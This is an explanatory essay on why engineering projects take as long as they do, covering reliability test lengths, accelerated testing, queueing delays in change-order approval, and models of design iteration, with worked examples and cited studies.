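### How long it takes to show a mean life of 1,000 hours

Statistics can set a minimum too. Suppose a company wants to show that its pumps run for an average of at least 1,000 hours before failing, and wants 90 percent confidence in the result. Assume for now that pumps fail at a constant rate, so that a pump that has run for 900 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If the mean life is M and the pumps run for a combined total of H hours, then:

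chance of no failures = e^(−H/M)

For 90 percent confidence, the test must be long enough that the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 10 percent if M were only 1,000 hours. Setting e^(−H/1,000) equal to 0.1 gives H = 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,303 unit-hours. One pump would have to run for 96 days, but ten pumps running at once would finish in about ten days, and a hundred would finish in less than one day.

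The test takes 2,303 unit-hours only if nothing fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 3,890 unit-hours, an increase of 69 percent. Even a product with a true mean life of 5,000 hours, five times the target, has a 37 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,303 unit-hours. A planner who schedules only the failure-free test is therefore likely to underestimate how long testing will take.

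The assumption of a constant failure rate is a bigger problem. Suppose every pump has a bearing that wears out after about 800 hours. A hundred pumps running for 23 hours each would probably show no failures, and the calculation would support a mean life above 1,000 hours, even though no pump could last that long. Running many new pumps for a short time gives almost no information about old ones.

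Engineers often describe wear-out with a formula called the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a unit survives to age t is:

chance of survival = e^(−(t/L)^s)

L is the age by which 63 percent of units have failed. The number s describes how the failure rate changes with age. If s is 1, the rate is constant and L equals the mean life. If s is 3, the rate rises steeply. To show with 90 percent confidence that L is at least 1,000 hours, n units must each run for t hours without a failure, where n × (t/1,000)^s = ln 10.

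| Pumps on test | Hours per pump, constant failure rate (s = 1) | Hours per pump, wear-out (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,303 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 230 | 613 |
| 100 | 23 | 285 |

Testing ten times as many pumps cuts the test to a tenth of its length if the failure rate is constant, but only to a little less than half with this wear-out pattern. Even a hundred pumps need about 12 days. The shorter tests in the last column depend on knowing that s is 3. Engineers usually learn this by running similar pumps until they fail, so a company without that history has to run the longer test at least once.

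### Accelerated testing

When a test would take longer than the schedule allows, engineers try to make the product age faster. Wasserman's *Accelerated Testing* connects this method to shrinking schedules in the car industry, where lead times had often exceeded 48 months a decade earlier but had fallen below 24 in some cases. On the shorter schedule, a carmaker can't wait for parts to age as slowly as they would in normal use.

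The simplest way to shorten a durability test is to remove idle time. A car that covers 15,000 miles a year will reach 150,000 miles in ten years. Drivers working in shifts at an average of 50 miles per hour could cover the same distance in 3,000 hours, or 125 days. The engine and suspension would get ten years' use, but the paint and rubber would have only about four months to deteriorate.

Engineers can also raise the stress. At the engine maker Detroit, they apply heat and vibration to parts such as a turbocharger's wastegate actuator, which helps control the boost pressure. They can also cycle the part much faster than in a durability or field test, according to Detroit's *Testing & Validating Products in the Engineering Lab*. To interpret such a test, engineers need a model of how damage depends on stress. For example, if fatigue damage per cycle grows with the fifth power of the load,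 a 20 percent higher load does about 2.5 times the damage (1.2⁵), so the test needs only about 40 percent as many cycles to cause the same damage.

The engineering company AVL sells a method that uses such damage models to relate tests on an engine rig to wear in the field. It reports that, in a case study with the engine maker Cummins, the method reduced the durability testing needed. That is plausible, because two tests often wear out the same part in the same way, and a good model can reveal the duplication. But AVL has an interest in the result, and less testing shortens a program only if that testing was on the critical path.

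For damage that comes from chemical reactions, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which estimates how much faster a reaction runs at a higher temperature:

acceleration = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E, the activation energy, is a measure of how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. Suppose an electronic part normally runs at 55 °C and engineers test it at 125 °C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the part ages about 78 times as fast, and a test of 1,000 hours represents almost nine years of continuous use. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22 and the same test represents about two and a half years. The result depends heavily on E, which engineers can't measure by testing at a single temperature.

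Too much stress in an accelerated test can also cause a failure that would never happen in normal use. A plastic clip that would last for decades at 55 °C may soften at 125 °C, and engineers who don't recognize the cause may spend weeks redesigning a sound part. A hot test can also miss problems caused by cold, moisture or repeated temperature changes. Engineers can check for such mistakes by comparing parts from the test with parts that failed in ordinary use. For a new material or mechanism, no parts have failed in ordinary use yet, so engineers would have to wait for the product to wear out before they could make the comparison.

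## Separating work from waiting

Project dates don't separate work from waiting. Timesheets don't either, because an engineer can be busy all day while most of her jobs sit untouched. Researchers have to track jobs instead of people to find the waiting.

Suppose a designer sends a drawing to a checker at 9 a.m. The checker is busy with earlier work until 1 p.m. He likes to check related drawings in pairs, so he does other things until the second drawing arrives at 3 p.m. Each check takes an hour, and he returns both drawings at 5 p.m.

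The first drawing spent eight hours with the checker. It waited four hours in a queue and three in a batch. The batch wait was two hours for its partner to arrive and one hour while the checker worked on the partner. Only one hour was processing, meaning work on the drawing itself. The checker's timesheet would show a full day's work and no waiting.

### Five hours of work that take 56 hours

In *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, Loch and Terwiesch (1999) separated work from waiting in the development of a car's climate-control system. They followed engineering change orders, which are formal requests to alter a part, drawing or program after its release. At the carmaker they studied, a change could take weeks or months, and in extreme cases more than a year, although the work on it typically took no more than two weeks.

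To explain the gap, they built a simplified model of the approval process. The inputs roughly reflect what they saw at the carmaker, but the resulting times are calculated, not measured. In the model, 20 change orders arrive at random moments during a 40-hour week. Utilization is the share of a person's available time spent working.

| Step | Work per change | Utilization | Average time at this step |
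|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers design a solution | 2 hours | 50% | 3 hours |
| One engineer simulates it | 1.6 hours, plus setup | 92.5% | 25 hours |
| An accountant checks the cost | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 1 hour |
| The project manager approves it at a weekly meeting | 10 minutes | 8% | 20 hours |
| A buyer orders the new parts | 45 minutes | 37.5% | 8 hours |

The cost check happens while the change waits for the meeting, so the total is 56 hours. Only about five of those hours, or 9 percent, are work. Loch and Terwiesch cite a similar share, 8.5 percent, from earlier research on change orders in airframe manufacturing. One change in ten takes more than 96 hours, or well over two working weeks. The model leaves out rejected changes, which have to go through the process again, and the time a supplier needs to make the new part.

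The simulation desk and the weekly meeting account for 45 of the 56 hours, but they cause delay in different ways.

### Why a queue forms before the desk is full

The simulation engineer has enough time for all the work that arrives. Changes wait mainly because they arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others. Three may arrive in one morning, or a difficult one may take all day, and the engineer falls behind. He can catch up only in the three hours he has spare each week, which are 7.5 percent of his working time. A six-hour backlog would therefore take about two weeks to clear.

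For one person who handles jobs one at a time, a standard approximation gives the average wait:

average wait = ½ × (A² + P²) × u/(1 − u) × average processing time

Here u is utilization. A measures how irregularly jobs arrive: it is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals, divided by their average. P is the same ratio for processing times. On a perfectly regular assembly line both are zero and nobody waits. Loch and Terwiesch considered 1 a reasonable estimate of both for change orders, which means very irregular work. With both at 1, adding the processing time to the wait gives a simple result:

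average total time = average processing time / (1 − u)

| Utilization | Average total time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 95% | 20 hours |
| 98% | 50 hours |

Terwiesch and Loch's companion paper, *Managing the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (1999), puts the usual utilization of engineers at 85 to 95 percent and attributes it to the high fixed costs of engineering departments. Across that range, the total time for a one-hour job, including waiting, rises from about 7 hours to 20. At the 98 percent or more that managers reported in Donald Reinertsen's informal survey, the same job would take more than a working week if the work were equally irregular.

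The curve is so steep near full utilization that a small error in the inputs can change the predicted time a lot. Loch and Terwiesch's description of the process gives 90 minutes for a simulation, but their utilization of 92.5 percent assumes 1.6 hours, which is six minutes more. With 90 minutes throughout, utilization would be 87.5 percent, and the formula would give about 16 hours at the simulation desk instead of 25. An analyst who gets processing times from interviews could easily be wrong by more than six minutes. In the companion paper's slightly different version of the example, with 19 changes a week and a two-hour simulation, 5.5 hours of work take 64 hours.

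The formula also gives a long-run average that assumes nobody in the office reacts to the queue. Real engineers stay late when work piles up, or move an urgent job to the front. Staying late shortens the queue, but moving one job forward mostly shifts the waiting to the other jobs.

### Projects that share engineers

Adler and colleagues (1995), in *From Project to Process Management*, applied the same reasoning to whole development organizations. They treated engineers as workstations and projects as jobs that are either being worked on or waiting. They pointed out that most planning tools treat each project as independent, although projects in the same firm compete for people and equipment. For example, the project that Loch and Terwiesch studied at the carmaker took up only about half of the engineers' time. A delay in that project could have started with a burst of work on another car,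 which the project's own schedule would not have shown.

According to Loch and Terwiesch, Adler and colleagues recommended limiting the number of projects under way, training technicians to take over some of the engineers' work, avoiding rush projects that delay the others, and tracking how long projects take. The reason for the limit follows from a general rule about queues. If the backlog is roughly stable, then:

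average number of open jobs = jobs finished per week × average weeks per job

In the climate-control model, the team finishes 20 changes a week and each takes 1.4 weeks, so 28 are open at any time. A manager can therefore estimate the elapsed time per change by dividing the number open by the number finished each week, without tracking individual changes.

Under the same rule, a firm that halves its open projects while finishing as many per year halves the average time per project. Some of that gain may be illusory if new projects wait longer before they count as open.

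### Waiting for a batch

The simulation engineer needs 30 minutes to prepare the software for each new type of problem. If he prepared it separately for each of the week's 20 changes, his work would take 42 hours, and he has only 40. He therefore handles similar changes in pairs, which cuts the total to 37 hours. One change in each pair has to wait for the other, but without batching the queue would keep growing.

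The weekly meeting also batches changes. Approval takes ten minutes, but a change that arrives at a random moment waits an average of half a week, or 20 working hours, for the meeting. The manager then releases about 20 changes at once. The buyer needs 15 hours to order all the parts, so the average change spends eight hours at this step, even though the buyer is busy with changes for only 37.5 percent of the week. The formula, which applies to changes that arrive one by one, had predicted one hour.

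If the manager held two evenly spaced meetings a week, the average wait for approval would fall to 10 hours. The buyer would receive 10 changes at a time instead of 20, which would cut the time changes spend with the buyer to about 4 hours. Together, these reductions would save 14 hours, a quarter of the total, without anyone working faster.

Other batches at the carmaker involved longer waits. Terwiesch and Loch report that a typical car project built about 70 prototype vehicles in five to ten waves over one to two years, and had more than 1,000 change orders. Engineers often had to hold a change until the next wave. With waves two months apart, a change that is ready at a random moment waits a month on average.

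Toolmakers also had a reason to save up changes to an injection mold, because each change meant taking the mold apart, moving it to the tool shop and cutting or welding it again. Engineers saved up changes for a similar reason. Before an engineer could move a cooling circuit in a crowded engine compartment, he had to load the relevant files and build a mental picture of the layout, which could easily take a whole day. Faster thinking would shorten that preparation, but it wouldn't bring the next prototype wave forward.

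### Shorter waits with the same staff

Loch and Terwiesch used their model to test several remedies, none of which adds people.

| Remedy | Steps affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation engineer works up to two extra hours in busy weeks and leaves early in quiet ones | Simulation | 25 hours | 14 hours |
| Simulation setup takes 5 minutes instead of 30 | Simulation | 25 hours | 10 hours |
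| The design engineers prepare the simulation files | Design and simulation | 28 hours | 12 hours |
| One person checks costs, approves changes and orders parts | Cost check, approval and ordering | 28 hours | 10 hours |

Utilization has uneven effects. Moving file preparation from the simulation group to the design engineers lengthens the design step by only an hour but shortens the simulation step by 17 hours. This was a realistic option at the carmaker, where the simulation group spent about a third of its time reworking computer models that the design engineers had made.

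Flexible hours, a shorter setup and the combined job together reduce the average from 56 hours to 20. This saving of 36 hours is less than the 44 hours the separate savings add up to, because flexible hours and the shorter setup reduce the same queue. The 90th percentile falls from 96 hours to 40, which could also reduce padding in schedules. Loch and Terwiesch argue that engineers who don't want to break a promise quote a time they can meet in nine cases out of ten, and a plan built from such promises is far too long.

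The fourth remedy saves time mostly because changes no longer wait for a weekly meeting, not because the jobs are merged. The person with the combined job is busy 83 percent of the time, far more than the accountant or the buyer was, and by the formula that should lengthen waits. By the same formula, the three original people would need only about 2.6 hours between them if the manager could approve each change as soon as it arrived. Merging the jobs may still be the practical way to end the meeting, since the manager spends 92 percent of his time on other coordination.

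The table omits pooling, in which several engineers share one queue, because its trade-offs were judged too complicated for the example. Pooling prevents one engineer from running out of work while another has a backlog. However, an engineer who switches between air ducts and electric motors loses time on each switch, and the varied mix of jobs can itself lengthen the queue.

### Measured idle time and estimated waste

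Some widely cited figures on waiting come from the Lean Aerospace Initiative, a research consortium of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the US Air Force and aerospace companies. *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual* (McManus, 2005) and *Lean Aerospace Engineering* (Murman, 2008) present these figures together, but the evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| Figure | What it describes | Evidence |
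|---|---|---|
| 62 percent idle | Engineering jobs | Researchers tracked jobs at a member company |
| 50–90 percent idle | Jobs in processes that firms had chosen to improve | Findings from improvement workshops |
| 40 percent pure waste, 29 percent necessary support, 31 percent adding value | Engineers' hours | Opinion survey at a 1999 workshop |
| 30 percent setup and waiting | Hours that engineers charged to projects | Survey of the aerospace and car industries |

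The 62 percent is the best of these figures for measuring waiting, because it comes from following jobs. At that rate, an average job took about 2.6 times as long as the work on it (1/0.38). The range of 50 to 90 percent is probably too high for engineering in general, because firms tend to choose their slowest processes for improvement. The 40 percent is based on what engineers considered wasteful, and another group could have judged differently.

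McManus also combines two of the figures. If someone is working on a job 38 percent of the time, and 31 percent of that work adds value, the job gains value only 12 percent of the time. He calls this combination "not strictly valid" in an endnote, because the numbers come from separate studies. The 12 percent is an illustration and shouldn't serve as a benchmark.

In the MIT master's thesis *Development of a Process for Continuous Creation of Lean Value*, Kato (2005) compared how long people waited for work with how long work sat idle. Kato used schedules, weekly reports and interviews to reconstruct three projects at two companies that wrote the software built into high-tech machines. The six engineers on Project A waited for work for a total of four hours in 50 weeks, but when someone put a task down, it sat idle for an average of 12 working days.

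Idle tasks in Project A accumulated 64 days of waiting in an average week. A working week has five days, so about 13 tasks were idle at any moment, or roughly two per engineer. About two-thirds of this waiting occurred because engineers had switched to a more urgent task in the same project or needed information from another task. One test waited 54 days while the hardware team redesigned a defective component, a delay that faster programming could have done little to shorten.

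Project C had five engineers and only a fifth as much idle time per week. Three projects are too few to establish the reason for the difference, but Project A involved major hardware changes and Project C didn't. Kato's totals leave out waits shorter than a day.

Waiting can create extra work as well. About 5 percent of the idle items in Project A needed at least some rework because something had changed in the meantime. The share rose by 0.54 percentage points for each working day of idleness, and redoing an item took 53 percent of the original effort on average. For a month of 21 working days, that gives:

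0.0054 × 21 × 0.53 ≈ 0.06

A month of waiting added about 6 percent to the work. This estimate is based on only about 15 spoiled items, and waiting would probably add less work to a project with stable requirements.

In *Value Stream Analysis of Manufacturing Engineering New Product Introduction Processes*, Maginness, Shehab and Beadle (2011) mapped how Rolls-Royce planned the manufacture of a complex component. When they classified whole activities, 94 percent of the lead time appeared to add value. They then separated work from waiting inside each activity and found that waiting made up 55 percent of the critical path. Of those 55 percentage points, 30 came from waiting for machines shared with regular production, 21 from waiting for suppliers and 4 from waiting for approvals.

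Engineers' manual work took up another 37 percent of the lead time, and automated work about 8 percent. Eliminating the manual work would have cut the lead time by about 37 percent, unless the waits also changed. The waits might not have changed much, because the machines were busy with regular production rather than the engineers' own jobs. The times are the engineers' estimates from 11 interviews.

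Whether the supplier's share counts as waiting depends on which company is being studied. While Rolls-Royce waited for a tool, its supplier may have been cutting metal. Estimating how much faster the tool could arrive would require separating work from waiting in the supplier's shop as well.

The percentage of time spent waiting also depends on the size of the job. In the climate-control model, 91 percent of the elapsed time was waiting, compared with 62 percent for the aerospace jobs and 55 percent at Rolls-Royce. A ten-minute approval can easily wait a hundred times as long as it takes to complete, but a two-month design task is unlikely to. Firms' waiting percentages are therefore comparable only if the jobs measured were of similar size.

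Some evidence suggests that firms can remove much of this waiting. McManus describes an aerospace company that reorganized its drawing releases so that drawings moved through one at a time. The company eliminated almost all the waiting and 63 percent of the signatures, and the average time fell sharply, although engineers charged almost as many hours as before. McManus reports that firms making such changes can typically expect to identify cuts of 50 to 75 percent in elapsed time, but only 0 to 25 percent in engineering effort. Companies are more likely to share successes than failures, so the average attempt probably achieves less.

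### What engineers do with their hours

Tracking jobs shows how long the work waits, but not what engineers do while they are busy. The workshop survey suggests that less than a third of their hours add value directly, though it relies on opinion. McManus claims that 30 to 40 percent of engineering effort is typically wasted, citing Joglekar and Whitney's *Where Does Time Go?* (2000), a study of how engineers use design software on complex electromechanical products. The 30 percent figure for setup and waiting in Murman's lecture probably comes from the same study.

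Kato grouped searching for information, travel, reviews, documentation and meetings as "motion", which was the most frequent type of waste in all three projects. But each occurrence was short, and after looking at the causes, Kato concluded that cutting this time was unlikely to improve development much. A lot of it was useful. Reviews, for example, take hours away from design but also catch errors.

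Some of this time is also thinking work. A faster reader would find a specification and finish a review document sooner. But an engineer who needs an answer that only a colleague knows still has to wait for that colleague. Time totals for categories such as "technical work" and "meetings" therefore don't directly show how many hours faster thinking could save.

### When the work itself gets faster

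Working faster also shortens the queue, so it helps even when jobs spend most of their time waiting. Suppose jobs arrive at a desk at random, at an average rate of 0.9 per hour. Each needs an hour of work on average, and processing times vary enough that P equals 1. The desk is busy 90 percent of the time, and a job takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 hours, to get through.

Now suppose a better tool halves the work to 30 minutes and jobs keep arriving at the same rate. Utilization falls to 45 percent, and the total time becomes 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.9 hours. Each job finishes 9.1 hours sooner, so a planner who subtracted only the half hour of saved work from the schedule would miss nearly all of the benefit.

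The gain could be lost if the number of jobs rises. A manager who sees the desk idle for more than half the day may send it more work or assign its owner to a second project. Kato observed that senior managers tend to treat idle engineers as a chance to cut staff. Designers who can produce a proposal in half the time may also produce twice as many. The formula shows how much extra work would cancel the gain.

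| Jobs arriving per hour | Change in workload | Utilization | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 45% | 0.9 hours |
| 1.35 | 50% more | 67.5% | 1.5 hours |
| 1.8 | Twice as many | 90% | 5 hours |
| 1.9 | 2.1 times as many | 95% | 10 hours |

If the workload doubles, each job takes half as long as it did originally, and the desk finishes twice as many. The gain in elapsed time disappears only when the workload reaches 2.1 times its old level. The objection is therefore right that a firm can use up most of the benefit by filling the spare time, but the firm would have to add a lot of work to end up with longer waits than before. Loch and Terwiesch's model can't predict how much work firms would add, because it takes the number of changes as given.

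Extra work can cause more delay for the person who handles it next. In the climate-control model, the simulation engineer can handle at most 21.6 changes a week in batches of two. If the design engineers sped up and sent him 22 a week instead of 20, his queue would keep growing, and changes would soon take longer than they did before.

Suppose instead that all the work in that model took half as long, including the simulations and their setup, and that 20 changes a week still arrived. By the same formulas, a change would spend about one hour in design, two in simulation and four at purchasing. The simulation engineer would no longer need to batch changes. But the manager would still meet the team once a week, so a change would still wait 20 hours for approval. The total would fall from 56 hours to about 27.

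Halving the work again would save only about four more hours. Even if every task took no time, the average change would still take 20 hours unless the manager approved changes more often.

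## Counting design iterations and the time they take

The climate-control model estimates the time for one pass through the approval process. Design tasks often need several passes, and each repeat adds work and waiting. To measure how much time the repeats add, researchers first have to decide what counts as one iteration.

### One project, several counts

A typical project at the carmaker that Terwiesch and Loch studied had more than 1,000 iterations if each change order counts as one, about 70 if each prototype vehicle does, and five to ten if each wave of prototypes does.

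Change orders and drawing revisions record changes to individual parts, so one problem can lead to several of them. If a bicycle lamp leaks, its designer may revise the drawings of the housing, the lens and the gasket, making three revisions in one design iteration. Another revision might only correct a spelling mistake. Revision numbers often start when the designer releases a drawing, so a lens that went through 40 versions on screen may appear in the records as revision 1.

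A count of prototypes differs from a count of design iterations because it leaves out iterations done on a computer and includes every copy in a batch. Twenty identical lamps sent to different tests at the same time belong to one iteration. For the same reason, the sharp rise in prototypes per car project during the 1990s doesn't mean that engineers went through twice as many iterations.

Project plans contain only the iterations that somebody expected. If a plan has an entry called "second prototype" and the team needs a third, the planner may extend that entry. The plan then shows a late task and no extra iteration.

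It's safer to count a design iteration only when new information led someone to repeat a task. This rule excludes doing the same strength calculation for ten different brackets, although some researchers would count that too. An afternoon spent adjusting a lens still counts as one iteration, and so does going back from final testing to the concept. A count therefore means little without the length of each iteration and the tasks it included.

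Researchers haven't settled on one definition of iteration. Wynn, Eckert and Clarkson, in *Modelling iteration in engineering design*, describe six perspectives and argue that no single model can fully capture it. Unger and Eppinger (2009), in *Comparing Product Development Processes and Managing Risk*, proposed measures based on iterations and reviews and tried them on ten companies. The companies' processes varied more than earlier work had documented, and software companies used more flexible processes than manufacturers did. I expect iteration counts from the two groups to be hard to compare, because a software team can often rebuild its product overnight.

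### Unexpected iteration at Intel

In a 1993 master's thesis at MIT, *Product development cycle time characterization through modeling of process iteration*, Sean Osborne measured how much time iteration added to chip development. Browning's *Use of Dependency Structure Matrices for Product Development Cycle Time Reduction* (1998) reports that Osborne did the work at Intel and that iteration accounted for between 13 and 70 percent of total development time.

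Later accounts of the thesis separate expected from unanticipated iteration. According to them, first-pass work and expected iteration together took an average of 70 percent of the lead time, and unanticipated iteration took the other 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. They give the range of 13 to 70 percent for unanticipated iteration only, whereas Browning gives it for iteration in general. If the later accounts are right, iteration as a whole took more than 30 percent of the lead time on average, because the 70 percent includes expected iteration.

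Expected iteration includes the rounds a team plans for while designing its own part of the product. Unanticipated iteration includes repeats caused by the team's own errors, other groups' errors and changes in product strategy. Better engineering might prevent some of the errors, but not the changes in strategy.

If first-pass work and expected iteration take 20 weeks, and unanticipated iteration makes up 13 percent of the lead time, the project takes 20/0.87, or about 23 weeks. At the average of 30 percent it takes about 29 weeks, and at 70 percent about 67. This spread is consistent with Osborne's finding that iteration was the main cause of variation in Intel's development times.

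These figures come from one chipmaker in the early 1990s, and Browning doesn't say how many projects they cover. They are weak evidence for how much iteration to expect in a pump or an aircraft. They also don't separate work from waiting. Repeating a chip design might take a few days of thinking and several weeks of waiting for new test chips, and all of that time would count toward the 30 percent.

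### A table of who needs what from whom

To reduce unplanned repeats, engineers need to know which tasks can force others to start again. A design structure matrix, a grid researchers use in process mapping, shows this. Browning traces its formal use in design to Steward's 1981 work. In *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993) used it to look for better ways to order tasks in complex projects. In *Tools For Innovation*, Roemer and Eppinger (2002) point out that the matrix follows the flow of information, while ordinary planning charts follow the flow of work.

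Browning illustrates the method with the example of putting on socks and shoes. Each X in the matrix means that the task in that row needs something from the task in that column.

| | Get socks | Get shoes | Put on socks | Put on shoes | Inspect shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Get socks** | – | | | | |
| **Get shoes** | | – | | | X |
| **Put on socks** | X | | – | | |
| **Put on shoes** | | X | X | – | |
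| **Inspect shoes** | | X | | | – |

The tasks are listed in the order the person does them, so an X below the diagonal is harmless because the earlier task has already supplied what the later one needs. The X above the diagonal marks a possible loop, since the person has to go back and get another pair if the shoes turn out to be scuffed.

No order removes this loop, because nobody can inspect shoes before getting them. But the person can shorten it by inspecting the shoes before putting them on. Suppose each task takes one minute and each pair has a 40 percent chance of failing the inspection in either order. On average, the person needs 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, extra pairs. In the original order, each extra pair adds three minutes, for getting the shoes, putting them on and inspecting them, so the average total is seven minutes. With the earlier inspection, the person doesn't put on pairs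 that fail, so each extra pair adds only two minutes and the average total falls to six minutes and 20 seconds.

The matrix also shows which tasks could run at the same time without causing repeats, such as getting the socks and getting the shoes. The basic matrix doesn't show whether the firm has enough people to do both at once.

### Ten weeks of work that take 13.5

Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design*, adapted the matrix to estimate time. They gave each task a fixed duration and replaced the marks with the probability that finishing one task would require repeating another.

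Suppose a designer takes four weeks to design the housing of a bicycle lamp (task A). An engineer then takes six weeks to design the circuit board (task B). There is a 40 percent chance that the finished board won't fit and the designer will have to redo the housing. Each time the designer redoes the housing, there is a 50 percent chance that the engineer will have to redo the board, and the new board may not fit either.

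Let b be the average time from the start of any board design to the end of the project, and let a be the average time from the start of a repeated housing design:

b = 6 + 0.4a

a = 4 + 0.5b

Solving these equations gives b = 9.5 weeks. Adding four weeks for the first housing design gives an average of 13.5 weeks, compared with ten weeks in a plan without loops.

Sixty percent of projects finish in ten weeks, another 20 percent redo only the housing and finish in 14, and the remaining 20 percent take 20 weeks or more, so no single project takes the average of 13.5 weeks. A manager who promises the lamp in ten weeks will usually be right, but when the lamp is late, it will be at least four weeks late.

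The average responds differently to different improvements.

| Change | Average weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| The chance of redoing the housing falls from 40 to 20 percent | 11.6 |
| Repeats take half as long as the first attempt | 11.75 |
| Every housing design takes half as long | 10.5 |
| Every board design takes half as long | 9.75 |
| Both tasks take half as long every time | 6.75 |

On average, the designer works on the housing 1.5 times and the engineer on the board 1.25 times. Cutting a week from the housing task therefore saves an average of 1.5 weeks, so a planner using a chart without loops will underestimate the benefit of faster work. This holds only if the whole task gets faster. If the designer spends two of the housing's four weeks waiting for a machined sample, working faster can shorten only the other two.

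Halving both task times halves the total time, but the repeats still take up about 26 percent of it. A firm could therefore become twice as fast and score no better on a measure like Osborne's.

Loops add much more time as the tasks depend on each other more closely. If both chances were 90 percent, the average would be 54.5 weeks, even though neither task took longer. Real engineers would probably change their approach before then, perhaps by sitting together and designing both parts at once.

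### Where the probabilities come from

Someone has to estimate the 40 percent and 50 percent chances. If the true chance of redoing the housing were 30 percent, the average would be 12.5 weeks, and if it were 50 percent, the average would be 14.7 weeks. An engineer could easily be wrong by that much about a design nobody has made before.

In *Development of a modelling framework for scheduling iteration*, Murphy and Ledwith (2012) point out that researchers have done very little to check such inputs. They worked with a large manufacturer of complex technology products that dealt with unplanned iteration only when it happened. Through interviews and focus groups there, they identified five factors behind it: how much virtual testing engineers did during design, how well they had defined the requirements, how much of the technology or process was new, what resources the project had, and how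 soon the product had to reach the market.

Murphy and Ledwith suggest estimating iteration from records of delays in a firm's past projects instead of asking for opinions. But late suppliers can also delay a project, so an analyst who attributes the whole delay to iteration will overestimate it. They also found that the manufacturer they studied couldn't change the order of its tasks, because it had already refined its process as far as the constraints allowed.

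Even with good inputs, Smith and Eppinger's calculation only covers tasks done one after another, and it assumes that the chance of having to repeat a task stays the same however many times the team has already repeated it. In practice, a third attempt may be more likely to work than a first. *An analytical approach to estimate the expected duration* (2016) extends the calculation beyond sequential projects and estimates how much the duration varies. For more complicated cases, researchers usually use simulation.

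### Reordering the design of an uncrewed aircraft

Browning and Eppinger (2002), in *Modeling impacts of process architecture on cost and schedule risk*, simulated the preliminary design of an uncrewed combat aircraft. Each activity had an uncertain duration and cost, and a chance of needing rework if its inputs changed. Rework could take less effort than the first attempt, because engineers had learned from that attempt. When an activity's result changed, other activities that had used the old result might also need rework.

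Browning and Eppinger ran the simulation many times for each arrangement of the activities to get a range of possible costs and finish dates. They compared each range with a target and weighted the misses by how much harm they would do, which gave one figure for cost risk and another for schedule risk. Changing the arrangement changed both figures, and some arrangements lowered one risk but raised the other.

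The lamp shows how such a trade can arise. Suppose each housing design costs $40,000, because it includes a machined sample, and each board design costs $8,000. The team could also design the board first. Assume the chances of a repeat stay the same, at 50 percent for the board after any housing design and 40 percent for the housing after a redone board.

| Order | Average time | Chance of taking more than 15 weeks | Average cost |
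|---|---|---|---|
| Housing first | 13.5 weeks | 20 percent | $70,000 |
| Board first | 14.75 weeks | 50 percent | $63,000 |

Starting with the board saves $7,000 on average, because the designer makes fewer of the expensive housings. But the engineer redoes the board more often, which takes six weeks each time, so the lamp is more likely to be late. A company that had to show the lamp at a trade fair in week 15 would probably pay the extra $7,000.

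The aircraft results depend on estimated inputs for one design process, so the size of the trade-off between time and cost is weak evidence about other products. The simulation is more useful as a warning that the fastest order of tasks may not be the cheapest.

### Computer projects that iterated more and finished sooner

Kathleen Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi found that projects with more design iterations took less time, whereas the repeats described so far only added time. Their 1995 study covered 72 projects at 36 computer companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Accelerating adaptive processes*, they took one major and one minor project from each company, used long surveys, and sent researchers to check the answers.

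Projects tended to be faster when they had more design iterations, more testing, frequent milestones, a powerful leader and a team drawn from several departments. Involving suppliers, using computer-aided design and overlapping the development steps were associated with faster projects only in mature parts of the industry, where products were more predictable. Neither planning nor rewarding people for keeping to the schedule helped.

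The link between more iterations and faster development is surprising, because a longer project has more time for extra rounds. But it doesn't prove that adding rounds makes a project faster. Teams whose products were quick to build and test could have run more rounds and still finished sooner because each round was short. Browning reads the evidence similarly, attributing the link to the iterations themselves being faster.

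The finding about computer-aided design is now of mostly historical interest, since the software of the early 1990s could do far less than today's.

Osborne's results and these can both be right. An iteration that Intel's engineers didn't anticipate could come late and undo finished work, while a computer company could choose to build a rough version early to learn from it. Kantomaa (2012) draws the same distinction in *Managing Iterations in Product Development*, a master's thesis on the electrical equipment company ABB. Kantomaa concludes that harmful iterations lengthen projects but that early iterations that provide feedback may speed them up, and proposes a process with more of these early iterations. The recommendation is based on one company's experience, not on a test of the process.

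### When another round saves time

Browning writes that a firm can speed up planned iteration by making each round faster or by having fewer rounds. Simulation and better design software can shorten rounds. Better coordination between teams can reduce the number needed, but a firm that simply stops iterating sooner risks a worse product.

Whether simulations or physical prototypes work better depends on how much each round achieves. Suppose a lamp uses 60 percent more power than its target, and the team has to get the excess below 5 percent. A simulation takes a week and lets the engineers cut the remaining excess by 30 percent. A physical prototype takes four weeks but lets them cut it by 60 percent.

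The team needs seven weeks for seven rounds of simulation, but 12 weeks for only three rounds with prototypes. If each simulation took two weeks instead of one, the seven rounds would take 14 weeks and prototypes would be faster. If each one-week simulation removed only 20 percent of the remaining excess, the team would need 12 rounds, which would take as long as the prototypes.

A failed design round can still be worth the time it took if it narrows down what to try next. Someone guessing a number from 1 to 100 can find it in at most seven guesses if told "higher" or "lower" after each one, but needs about 50 on average if told only "right" or "wrong". Similarly, a water test on a lamp is more useful if it shows where the water got in than if it shows only that the lamp failed.

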